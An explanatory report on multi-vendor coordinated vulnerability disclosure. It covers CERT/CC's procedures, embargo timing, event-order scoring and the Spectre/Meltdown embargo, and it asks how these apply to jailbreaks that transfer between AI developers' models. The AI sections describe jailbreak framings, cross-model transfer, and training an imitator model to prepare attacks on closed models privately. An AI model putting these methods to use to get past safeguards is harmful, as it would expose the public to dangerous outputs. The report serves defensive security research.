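# Coordinated disclosure across many vendors and whether it can work for AI developers

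## What an embargo is and how AI models differ from software

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a security flaw before telling the public, with an agreed plan for publication. A flaw is anything in a product that lets someone break its security rules, such as a programming mistake that lets a stranger read another person's files. The finder is the person or team that discovers and reports the flaw, and the vendor is the organisation responsible for the product. The embargo is the period before the agreed publication date, during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret.

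Sometimes a third party, the coordinator, contacts the vendors and manages the embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. The aim is to limit attackers' advantage until a flaw is fixed, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The practice arose in software, but developers of AI models now have a similar problem because a single attack can work on models from several companies.

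### One vendor

Disclosure to a single vendor has five steps. The finder reports the flaw, usually with instructions for reproducing it. The vendor's engineers confirm that it is real and decide how urgent it is. They write a fix and test it. The vendor then publishes the fix with a notice describing the flaw, and the finder often publishes an account on the same day. Finally, users install the fix, and they remain vulnerable until they do.

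The reason for publishing a flaw is to get people to install the fix, which takes effort and which they put off unless they have a reason. CERT/CC warns that a fix whose release notes leave out the flaw will reach far fewer machines. But the notice also helps attackers, and so does the fix, since anyone can compare the old program with the new one and work out what changed. AI has made this much quicker. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, used to allow vendors 90 days to repair a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. The team is giving that up because an attack on the same day as the fix is now a reasonable assumption, according to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*. It will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026) in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. The AI developer Anthropic, whose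 models find flaws in other people's software, has cut its own period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

A finder can also publish everything at once, with little or no warning to the vendor. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lays out the argument that this lets users learn how exposed they are, take precautions and demand a fix, and lets other researchers check the claim. The argument is strongest when attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then hides it mainly from the people in danger.

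The finder can also keep the flaw secret permanently. Most attackers will never learn of a flaw that nobody publishes, and for some flaws secrecy may be the best protection available. When an attack could kill people or do severe economic damage, CERT/CC accepts that it may be prudent to withhold a report indefinitely, until patching or obsolescence has reduced the number of vulnerable systems, but only while there are no signs that adversaries know about the flaw. It is hard to tell how well permanent secrecy works in general, because the public by definition doesn't know about the flaws that stay secret.

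Coordinated disclosure takes something from each of these but does not settle how much detail to publish on the day. A finder can tell users enough to protect themselves and hold back the working attack. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did roughly this on 5 December 2026, when they announced that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, named no algorithm, and urged everyone to move faster to newer standards that rest on different mathematics. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company will publish its methods.

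### Many vendors

Suppose twenty vendors' products have the same flaw. Each vendor goes through the five steps at its own speed, so one may be ready before the rest. If it publishes, its customers can protect themselves, but attackers learn of a weakness that the other nineteen vendors haven't repaired. If it waits, its customers stay exposed to a flaw it could fix today. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* describes both problems and says there is no single right answer. Vendors usually compromise by agreeing to publish on the same date. To persuade the fast vendors to wait, CERT/CC reminds them that there will be other cases, and that a vendor that repeatedly releases early probably won't be notified next time.

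Releasing the fix early and quietly does not solve the problem, because the fix reveals the flaw. The problem is worst for open-source projects, since much of their repair work is public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, which makes embargoes in these projects less effective.

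A common date also does not oblige anyone to act on it. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes flaws in systems that AI agents use to buy and pay for things. The researchers told three vendors on the same day, 6 July 2026, and set a 90-day embargo. When they released the paper, which leaves out the exploits and the exact locations in the code, Google's reward programme had declined the reports and the other two vendors had not yet answered.

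The difficulty of coordination depends on how the vendors came to share the flaw, because that determines who has to write the fix. The most common cause is a shared component, such as a library, which is ready-made code from one supplier. The Log4Shell flaw of 2021, for example, was in a logging library that many products used. In such cases the supplier writes one fix and every vendor adds it to its own products, but this can still take a long time. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes how the fix for a library flaw reaches Android phones. The library's developer writes the fix, Google adds it to Android, the phone maker adds it to its own version of Android, and the network carrier tests the result before the phone's owner gets it. Each extra step lowers the chance that the fix arrives in time, or at all.

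A common design is harder to deal with, because several vendors have adopted the same unsafe idea or made the same mistake, and each must write its own fix. Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws that became public in 2018, came from a technique that several manufacturers used to speed up their chips. Programmers can also produce a shared flaw by copying the same bad example from a book or tutorial. CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps whose encrypted connections an eavesdropper could intercept. The case involved thousands of vendors and arose partly because developers had repeated the same errors in parallel.

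A flaw in a common protocol lies in the written rules that products use to communicate, or in the reference program that accompanies them. Vendors test their products against that reference, so a vendor that followed it faithfully has the flaw too, and nearly every product with the feature needs work. CERT/CC counts the 2002 flaws in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex cases it has coordinated.

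Still, in all these cases somebody can name what the vendors have in common. A library appears in a list of components and a protocol has a published specification, so a coordinator can work out which vendors to contact.

### Models that share no code

An AI developer, the counterpart of a vendor, is an organisation that trains and releases an AI model. Users can reach a closed model only through servers that its developer or a partner controls, so the developer can change the model there. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies.

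Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, for instance by framing the request as role-play or translating it into an uncommon language. Some developers add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both the model's training and the classifier. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the classifier out. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful outputs on a model, but it may not work on other developers' models. The tendency of an attack built on one model to work on others is called transfer.

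Some shared AI flaws are ordinary component flaws, because a company that builds a product on another firm's model takes on that model's weaknesses. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute notes that people tend to report an AI flaw to a single vendor without checking who else has the same structural weakness.

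Transfer between rival developers' models is more surprising, since the models may share no code or parameters. But developers train on large, overlapping collections of text, use similar architectures, and train models to refuse by similar methods. Models made this way can come to represent text internally in similar ways, so an input that causes one to fail may cause another to fail too.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested that explanation on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests, collected ten answers per model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts, and had another model score how harmful and helpful each answer was. To measure how alike the models were, they fed each one 10,000 harmless prompts, recorded its internal representation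 of each prompt, and checked how far two models agreed on which prompts lay close together. The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer.

A further experiment suggests the link is causal. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another, using only its answers to harmless questions. The two became more alike, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the original. All the models in the experiment were open-weight, but the method requires only ordinary answers from the target, which closed models also give. An attacker could in principle train an imitator and use it to prepare an attack in private.

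How much overlap to expect is less certain. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took 150 small models, built from 25 collections of training data with three separate training runs on each, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They then correlated the results, where 1 would mean that two models gave way in exactly the same pattern:

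| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same initial training run, with only the order of the later safety training changed | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the training run | 0.779 |

The title stresses the drop after the first row. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on a model from a fresh run on the same data in only 27% of pairs. The last row matters more for an embargo. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 8% less often on a model with different data and a different run. These models each had a billion parameters, with the same architecture and safety training, so commercial rivals' models probably share fewer weaknesses. Angell and colleagues also describe transfer as inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training, and neither experiment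 included a safety classifier. A finder would be wrong to assume either that every new jailbreak works everywhere or that one works only where it was first tried.

Similar training is therefore a fourth way for products to share a flaw, and the old procedures suit it poorly. It most resembles a common design, because each developer must produce its own fix. But no manual or parts list shows which models have the weakness, so somebody has to try the attack on each one and measure how often it succeeds. No common supplier can issue a repair for everyone, and a complete repair may not exist.

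In 2020, CERT/CC published a note on a weakness in machine-learning classifiers. Classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, will misjudge inputs that an attacker has slightly altered. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note described no particular product. It knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended training on examples of the attack, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out. In its guide, CERT/CC asks whom it should have called. The researchers who devised the method cannot repair other people's systems, and outsiders often cannot tell which products use it. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 also lie in shared mathematics, but a replacement was ready and governments could tell everyone to adopt it.

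Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so a finder whose attack works on many systems has to report it to each developer separately. How much detail the report should contain is debatable. A software vendor wants the exact steps, but for jailbreaks found in benchmark testing, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends giving developers the general mechanism of the failure and withholding the exact prompts, partly so that developers do not simply block those prompts and leave the weakness in place. Authorised auditors would still see everything.

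### What the secrecy has to buy

An embargo leaves users at risk from its first day. They keep using a product that the finder and the vendor know is unsafe, and they cannot take precautions against a danger they don't know about. Meanwhile, someone outside the embargo may find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort in 2026 to deal with critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The security company Wiz had found the same flaws independently. Wiz reported them and helped with the effort, which a criminal group that found them would not have done.

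An embargo can increase readiness, the share of exposed users who are protected at a given moment. It is worth having if the added readiness on publication day prevents more harm than secrecy allowed in the meantime. If vendors cannot produce even a partial defence in the time available, waiting has no benefit.

A software customer who installs a fix is protected from that flaw even if other vendors are slower to protect their customers. With a jailbreak, the user is often the attacker, and the people in danger may never have used the model. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that is good enough to give it. If nineteen of twenty developers block an attack by the agreed date and the twentieth, with a comparable model, does not, the nineteen have done more to protect their own reputations than to protect the public. Other attacks are more like software flaws. When an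 attacker hijacks an AI agent that can read a customer's mail, the customer is the victim, and a fix by that agent's developer helps even if no other developer acts.

How many developers must be ready for an embargo to be worthwhile depends on the harm. An embargo on an attack against a product's own users can be worthwhile even if only some developers are ready. For a jailbreak that gives access to dangerous knowledge, the developers of nearly every model capable of providing that knowledge would have to be ready before the jailbreak became known, including those whose models anyone can already download.

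## How a coordinator runs a case with many vendors

A coordinator finds the vendors, puts them in touch with one another, proposes a disclosure date and publishes an account at the end. It has no authority over the vendors and no product of its own to repair. CERT/CC describes its procedure in detail, and in 2025 it handled a case of jailbreaks that worked on several developers' models.

### From report to publication

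A case starts when a finder fills in a form on CERT/CC's website. The report stays "pending" while staff check it and ask the finder questions, according to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*. Staff turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. CERT/CC's standard reasons for taking a case include a flaw that affects several vendors and a vendor that has not answered the finder for about two weeks.

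CERT/CC then works out whom to tell. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), given to a US Senate committee when Manion led CERT/CC's vulnerability analysis, describes the usual order. CERT/CC first tells the vendors that made the flawed part, since they can repair it. It then tells downstream vendors, which build that part into their own products. In rare cases, it also tells large service providers and operators of critical infrastructure.

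The list of vendors grows as the case goes on. A vendor that finds a flaw in a shared library can ask CERT/CC to contact the library's other users without revealing who reported it. A company that hears about a case can ask to join it. CERT/CC also sometimes passes information to coordinators in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, which can reach vendors that CERT/CC cannot.

CERT/CC tells more people about a flaw than many vendors would like. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw. The companies that handled Spectre and Meltdown told far fewer people, and did not tell CERT/CC before the flaws became public.

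The invitation to a case reveals almost nothing about the flaw. One such invitation, CERT/CC's *New Case Available* (2023), ended up in a mailing list's public archive. It tells the recipient that there is new information about a flaw that may affect its products, and includes a link to case 947 with a request to log in. Someone reading the archive would learn that a case existed, but not the product or kind of flaw involved.

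CERT/CC coordinates cases through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a website where each case has a private message board. For its first few decades, it instead sent every vendor a separate encrypted email. This kept the vendors from learning about each other, but every question and answer had to go through CERT/CC, which became a bottleneck in busy cases. Having the parties write to each other directly would have been worse, because N participants form (N² − N)/2 pairs. Five participants have 10 possible conversations, ten have 45, and a case with twenty vendors, a finder and a coordinator has 231.

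Everyone in a VINCE case can see who else is there and read the same posts. A vendor can write privately to CERT/CC but not to another vendor, and the finder can appear under a pseudonym. Anyone who joins late can read the whole earlier discussion, which saves a lot of repetition but also means that the last company to join could leak as much as the first. CERT/CC's *Communication Topology* acknowledges that some parties never join and that CERT/CC can't coordinate effectively if VINCE goes down.

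CERT/CC asks each vendor whether the flaw is real, whether a recent or coming release deals with it, and if not, when a fix might be ready. The vendor then marks itself "affected", "not affected" or "unknown". According to CERT/CC's *For Vendors*, "affected" also covers products that the vendor has already fixed, no longer supports or has decided not to fix, because customers may still be running them. Other vendors cannot see a vendor's answer before publication unless that vendor chooses to share it.

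A vendor can add a statement, which CERT/CC publishes word for word, and CERT/CC can publish its own comment alongside if it disagrees. It would be harder to classify developers as affected or unaffected by a jailbreak, which might work on one model nine times in ten and on another once in fifty. The participants would have to agree how often an attack must succeed before a developer counts as affected.

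One to two weeks before publication, CERT/CC normally shares a draft of its notice with the vendors and the finder so they can correct mistakes. The flaw also gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, so that everyone's notices clearly refer to the same flaw. On the publication date, CERT/CC publishes its notice, called a Vulnerability Note, and the vendors and the finder usually publish their own. CERT/CC makes the final decision on the content and timing of its note, but the finder may publish at any time.

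### Forty-five days

By default, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC (2000) introduced the rule on 9 October 2000, and it is still in force. Under the policy, the 45 days run from the initial report, but in CERT/CC's instructions to finders and vendors, they run from its first attempt to contact the vendor. Vendors can negotiate a different date.

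CERT/CC describes its 45-day deadline as a compromise. Meeting it is already tough for a large organisation, and CERT/CC doubts that a shorter deadline would help. But without a deadline, finders who lose patience often feel they have to publish the flaw themselves to force the vendor to act.

CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. It will allow more time if the repair requires hard changes, such as a new version of a standard or work on the core of an operating system. These two grounds can conflict, because some of the most serious flaws are also the hardest to repair. The policy has no formula for such cases and leaves CERT/CC to judge what is best for the community overall. A jailbreak that gave access to dangerous knowledge and had no complete fix would be such a case.

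Having more vendors to wait for is a reason to allow more time, but each one is also another possible leak. Manion concluded from experience that broader cases need shorter embargoes. Manion also knew of only "a few leaks" by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. That is a good record, but it covers cases of every size, so it is weak evidence about an embargo with dozens of members.

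The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is an international association of people who handle such cases. Its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) recommends a "reasonable embargo period", whereas CERT/CC specifies a number of days. The embargo applies unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or being exploited. Much of the advice is about preparing before a flaw is found. Vendors should know their suppliers, customers and competitors, and have secure ways to reach them. If several coordinators are involved, one should take the lead. A group that shares confidential information could expel a member who leaks it.

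FIRST and CERT/CC differ more sharply over partial notice. When many vendors are involved and secrecy is hard to keep, FIRST suggests that a finder or vendor could announce early that a flaw exists. The announcement could name the product, the worst possible effect and where details will appear, but give no hint of how to exploit the flaw. On 28 April 2016, the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, announced that it would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May. That gave users and downstream vendors five days to find their copies and arrange for staff to install the update.

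CERT/CC advises, "Don't tease," because in its experience a skilled person who learns that a particular feature has a flaw can often find it unaided. This advice can be reconciled with giving advance notice, since the danger depends on how far the notice narrows the search. A notice of "several serious flaws" in OpenSSL narrows it little, because the library is large and the flaws could be anywhere in it. An announcement that some jailbreak works on many AI models would narrow the search even less, because attackers already expect such jailbreaks to exist, but naming the technique would be much riskier.

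### Telling skill from luck

If a case ends without an attack, the coordinator may have done well or may simply have been lucky. Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC devised a model to separate the two. It reduces a case to six events:

| Letter | Event |
|---|---|
| V | The vendor learns of the flaw |
| F | A fix is ready |
| D | The fix is installed and in use |
| P | The public learns of the flaw |
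| X | A method of exploiting the flaw becomes public |
| A | Attacks using the flaw occur |

Six events can happen in 720 orders, but a vendor has to know about a flaw (V) before it can fix it (F), and the fix has to exist before anyone can install it (D). That leaves 120 orders. Two simplifying assumptions reduce these to the 70 listed in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*. The first is that vendors follow the news, so if the public learns of the flaw (P) before the vendor does, the vendor learns immediately afterwards. The second is that publishing an exploit (X) reveals the flaw, so if X comes before P, P follows immediately.

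CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* uses twelve preferences to determine which orders of events are better. Nine of them are that each of the defenders' steps (V, F and D) should happen before each of the dangerous ones (P, X and A). The other three are that the public should learn of the flaw before an exploit appears, that it should learn before attacks begin, and that an exploit should become public before attacks begin. The last preference is there because defenders are better off having seen a working method if attackers already have it, and it is not an argument for publishing exploits.

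In a well-run embargo, the finder might tell the vendor (V), which writes a fix (F) and publishes it with a notice (P). Users then install the fix (D) before somebody publishes an exploit (X) and attackers try it (A). This order meets every preference but one of the 12, "installed before the public knows". For most software that miss is hard to avoid, because people don't install a fix they haven't heard of. Meeting all 12 requires a vendor that can install the fix itself, as a company can when the product runs on its own servers.

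The worst order is A, X, P, V, F, D, which meets none of the 12 preferences. Attackers use the flaw first. Someone then publishes the method, the public learns about the flaw from that, and the vendor learns about it from the public. Work on a fix starts only after attackers and the public know about the flaw.

The model's baseline for luck alone treats each event that could happen next as equally likely. Four events are possible at the start (V, P, X and A), so the chance that attacks come first is 1/4. Three events are then possible, so the chance that the exploit comes next is 1/3. The order of the remaining events is then fixed, which gives the worst order a probability of 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/12. In the well-run embargo, more than one event is possible at every step but the last. Its probability is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/384, so the worst order is 32 times as likely by chance.

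The same calculation gives a chance rate for each preference, and these vary a lot. In CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories*, the vendor learns of the flaw before attacks begin 75% of the time by luck alone, so achieving this proves little. Users have the fix before the public learns of the flaw only 3.7% of the time. The skill score for a preference is

skill = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

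A score of 0 means results no better than luck, and 1 means success every time. If vendors learned of the flaw before attacks in 80% of cases, compared with the 75% expected from luck, the score would be (0.80 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or only 0.2.

Microsoft does far better than chance at having fixes ready before the public learns of a flaw. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* covers 2,694 flaws that the company patched, and the fix was ready first for 2,610 of them, about 97%. Chance would give 11%, so the formula gives a score of about 0.965. But Microsoft is one large vendor with an experienced security team, and it was mostly repairing its own products.

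In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the model to a more varied group of vendors. From March 2021 to March 2023, they recorded unsolicited internet traffic on a changing set of servers and found attacks on 63 newly published flaws, ranging from bugs in obsolete routers to Log4Shell. Disclosure across these vendors beat chance but showed less skill than in the single-vendor data. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since every flaw in the sample had attracted attackers, but it suggests that Microsoft's record is a poor guide to what many vendors will achieve together.

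Pauley and colleagues also found that judging disclosure flaw by flaw can make it look worse than it is. By the model's yes-or-no measure, disclosure succeeded 56% of the time. But existing detection rules, which let a network recognise and block a known attack, would have stopped 95% of the attack traffic, because most of it came after the rules were available. Pauley and colleagues recommend including the companies that write these rules in embargoes, since customers can add a rule faster and more confidently than they can update software. An AI developer's safety classifier does a similar job, so the idea is promising for jailbreaks too.

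A more basic limitation for anyone designing an embargo is that the model records the order of events but not the time between them. A fix that is ready one minute before publication scores the same as one that is ready a month before, so no one can tell from the scores whether a 45-day embargo is better than a 90-day one. The chance baseline is also artificial, because attackers and engineers do not act at random. CERT/CC suggests that an analyst could instead compare a team with the average of other teams.

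### When some vendors are ready and others are not

The model gives each vendor its own V, F and D, while P, X and A apply to all vendors at once. CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* describes the usual practice as close to majority rule. If four of five vendors have a fix, for example, the group acts as though all five did. Coordinators adjust this case by case, according to how many users the slow vendor has and how dangerous their exposure would be. CERT/CC says there is no clear consensus on the right policy.

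Majority rule suits flaws where each vendor's fix protects its own customers, but not jailbreaks that give access to dangerous knowledge, since an attacker needs only one unprepared developer. For such cases, CERT/CC proposes a scoring method that looks for a high median skill score across vendors, but the median can be high even if one vendor has no defence. CERT/CC partly corrects for this by also looking for little variation between vendors. For this kind of jailbreak, though, the most useful figure would be the result for the least prepared developer whose model is capable enough to do harm.

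### Vultron and the life of an embargo

VINCE is a single website under one organisation's control. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) instead proposed a set of rules that would let many organisations' own systems exchange case information directly. CERT/CC still describes Vultron as a research project, but it is useful here because it spells out what people in an embargo usually leave vague.

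Each participant in Vultron keeps three separate records. The first tracks whether the participant has received the report, judged it valid or invalid, accepted or deferred it, and closed it. The second tracks the embargo, and the third tracks the case itself, using the six events above. Separate records let participants disagree about one thing while agreeing about another. For example, a vendor may defer the report because it thinks the flaw is too minor to work on now, but still be willing to keep the flaw secret for the sake of the others. According to CERT/CC's *Report Management Interactions Between CVD Participants*, each participant can change its own report record without changing anyone else's.

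One participant proposes an embargo, and the others accept or reject it. Once they accept, it is active. A participant that needs more time, or wants to publish sooner, can propose a revision, but the existing date stays in force unless the others accept the change. A participant can also announce that the embargo is over, after which it cannot restart. *Vultron Update* (2023) defines a separate message for each step, so participants don't have to guess whether silence means consent.

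A vendor that rejects a revision has still agreed to the original date, but one that rejects the first proposal has agreed to nothing. It is therefore safer to settle the terms before sending the details, so that a vendor that refuses doesn't yet know anything worth leaking. If a vendor refuses the proposal, the others can offer a shorter embargo or go ahead without it. Manion told the Senate that coordinators sometimes leave a vendor out on purpose, when its disclosure policy conflicts with the embargo or they don't trust it to cooperate. Coordinators can also wait until a few days before publication to tell a vendor that accepts only short embargoes. This gives that vendor's customers less protection but lowers the risk to other vendors' customers.

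A vendor that leaves an active embargo is a bigger problem because it already knows about the flaw. The remaining participants can stop sending it new information and disclose the flaw earlier than planned. If the vendor publishes, the embargo ends for everyone. CERT/CC advises everyone in a case to be ready for this at any time and to publish whatever advice they have as soon as the flaw becomes public, even if the fixes are unfinished.

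### What a coordinator cannot do

A coordinator can't force a vendor to reply. If a vendor stays silent, CERT/CC tries to get it to take part and can then publish without it, according to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*. If the silent vendor supplies other companies, CERT/CC tries to warn them before the publication date. The threat of publication gives vendors a good reason to reply, but if a vendor still doesn't, its customers learn about the vulnerability at the same time as attackers and have no fix to install.

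A coordinator cannot enforce secrecy. VINCE shows everyone who joins a case a reminder that CERT/CC's disclosure policy applies, but the finder can still publish. The threat of exclusion from later embargoes should matter to a company that expects to need warnings for years, but it is weak against one that rarely takes part in such cases or sees a large advantage in publishing first.

A coordinator can only contact vendors it knows about, and this is the hardest limit to get around. Manion thought it almost inevitable that a large case would either miss a downstream vendor or keep some vendors waiting for others. FIRST's guidelines describe a flaw called httpoxy, which affected a common method of connecting web servers to other programs. Someone found it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how many other products had it. The first such investigation came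 in 2016, after an exploit turned up in real use, and it led to 14 separate CVE entries.

Lists of the components in each product would help coordinators trace shared code, although CERT/CC still considers the problem unsolved. It also does not expect one global coordinator to be able to handle nearly every case. Manion suggested a more formal network of coordinators, perhaps including national ones, but noted that vendors may hesitate to tell governments about flaws. Open-weight models would make it harder for any such network to compile a complete contact list, because anyone can download one and build a product on it without telling its developer.

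## Who was told about Spectre and Meltdown, and who was not

Intel, AMD and Arm, whose designs are in most of the world's computers and phones, ran the embargo on Spectre and Meltdown without a coordinator such as CERT/CC. It lasted 216 days, from 1 June 2017 to 3 January 2018, almost five times CERT/CC's default disclosure period. By the end, thousands of people knew about the flaws, but many companies and agencies responsible for protecting others did not.

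### Why so many companies had to act

When a program's next step depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory, the processor saves time by guessing the likely path and starting work on it, which engineers call speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data that is much faster to read than main memory. An attacker can exploit these traces by getting the processor to speculatively read a secret number and then read the location with that number in a row of memory locations. If the secret is 7, the data at location 7 is now in the cache. The attacker then times a read of every location in the row and learns the secret because location 7 is the fastest. Paul Kocher, one of the people who discovered Spectre, explained the method at a workshop recorded in the National Academies'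 *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*.

Meltdown lets an ordinary program read memory that belongs to the operating system. It mainly affected Intel chips. Spectre makes another program leak its own data, and it affected chips from all three companies. It is harder to exploit than Meltdown but also harder to fix (Hackett, 2018).

The chip makers could not fix either flaw by themselves. They could change the microcode, the low-level instructions that a processor loads when it starts, but operating systems also had to change how they separate their own memory from programs' memory. Browser makers had to act because a web page can run code on a visitor's computer. Cloud companies were especially exposed because they run different customers' programs on the same processor. Manion told the Senate that only newly designed chips would completely eliminate most of the flaws, and Kocher thought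 manufacturers might keep making vulnerable chips for up to 30 years.

### The circle widens

Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to the three chip makers on 1 June 2017. Project Zero's usual 90 days would have ended on 30 August, but the team extended the deadline to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to AMD's account in AppleInsider's *Intel failed to disclose Meltdown and Spectre to government*. It left the chip makers to decide who else should know. Testimony and conference talks from 2018 give a fairly good picture of when the news reached each group:

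| When | Who learned of the flaws | Time left before publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm | 216 days |
| By about 11 June | Arm customers that design their own processors | About 206 days |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team | About 171 days |
| Around late October | Maintainers of the Linux kernel | About 10 weeks |
| End of November | Red Hat, a Linux distributor | About 5 weeks |
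| Around Christmas | The BSD projects | About 11 days |
| 3 January 2018 | CERT/CC, the US Department of Homeland Security and many smaller clouds | None |

Google's place in the table is odd, since its own employee had found the flaws. Project Zero treats Google like any other company so nobody can accuse it of giving its employer early warnings. A third of the way through its email to the chip makers, Project Zero said that it had not told Google and that the chip makers were now responsible for telling others. They missed the passage and assumed that Google knew, so Google lost 45 days. Matt Linton of Google's incident response team gave this account in SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018).

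Microsoft heard about the flaws before Google did, but nobody brought web browsers into the work until late October, when Microsoft told the other companies that it had built a working browser attack. SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports this from a panel at the Black Hat security conference, where Christopher Robinson of Red Hat complained that chip makers rarely talk to one another. For five months, each company mostly worked alone or through the chip makers.

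That changed in early November, when the chip makers, finders and a few other vendors met in person. Lawyers first had to draw up an agreement to protect trade secrets, according to SC Magazine (2018). Paul Turner, a Google engineer, had devised a software defence, and at the meeting he explained it to Microsoft and other competitors. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response, called the meeting a turning point. Linton said that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another". Rival AI developers would have similar reasons for caution, so settling the legal terms before anyone discovers an attack would help.

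The chip makers mostly gave early notice to those who could help write a fix. Kim (2018), then Arm's chief marketing officer, explained in *Testimony of Joyce Kim* how Arm applied this to its own customers. Within ten days, Arm told the customers that license its architecture and design their own processors, because only they could check those designs. It waited until January 2018 to tell customers that manufacture processors designed entirely by Arm, because they would not need to create their own fixes.

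The rule is sensible for people who write fixes, but it leaves out those who have to install them. The chip makers also did not apply it well to the people who write fixes. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports that the Linux kernel maintainers joined only around late October, although Linux runs much of the cloud. Kees Cook, a Google engineer who works on Linux security, had pushed to include them, and said that work on the kernel then seemed to speed up. Robinson had to be "very vocal" to get other commercial Linux companies included, although they helped develop the fixes. The BSD projects, which make a family of free operating systems, had about eleven days' notice, over Christmas. Benno Rice, a FreeBSD developer, did not think anyone had acted out of malice.

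Meanwhile, other researchers found the same flaws independently and joined the embargo. A team at Graz University of Technology finished a working attack on 3 December and emailed Intel at once. Nine days later Intel replied that it already knew, that the matter was top secret, and that the team could publish on a set date, according to a Verge story quoted in Adafruit's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018). Researchers at other universities and companies also found the flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. The flaws had been in processors for about two decades, but these discoveries came within months of each other, probably because several groups had begun to study the same features.

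### Chinese customers and American agencies

Before Spectre and Meltdown were made public, Intel told a small group of customers about them but did not tell the US government. The group included Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, and, according to someone familiar with the company, Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported this in January 2018, in an article that Fox Business carried as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. Senator John Thune later named Huawei as another Chinese company that had known.

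Staff at the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. The White House's top cybersecurity official said the National Security Agency had not known either. In a letter to a House committee, Intel (2018) confirmed that CERT/CC and the department's computer emergency team, US-CERT, both found out on 3 January. The other six companies the committee wrote to had not told them either. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) reports that IBM said it had contacted the government before publication. If it did, the warning did not reach the agencies that advise the public.

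It is uncertain whether the Chinese government learned of the flaws early. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, called it a "near certainty" because the authorities there routinely monitor such communications. Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018) reported that witnesses at a Senate hearing also thought it likely. Alibaba called the suggestion that it had shared information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo pointed to its confidentiality agreement with Intel. At Black Hat, a Lenovo employee in the audience said that only about a dozen colleagues had known, all of them in the United States, and that none had told the Chinese government. Security researchers told the *Journal* that there was no evidence of misuse. The suspicion rests on how China treats its companies in general. Nobody has produced a record of the information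 reaching the government, though an intelligence agency that had it would have tried to leave no such record.

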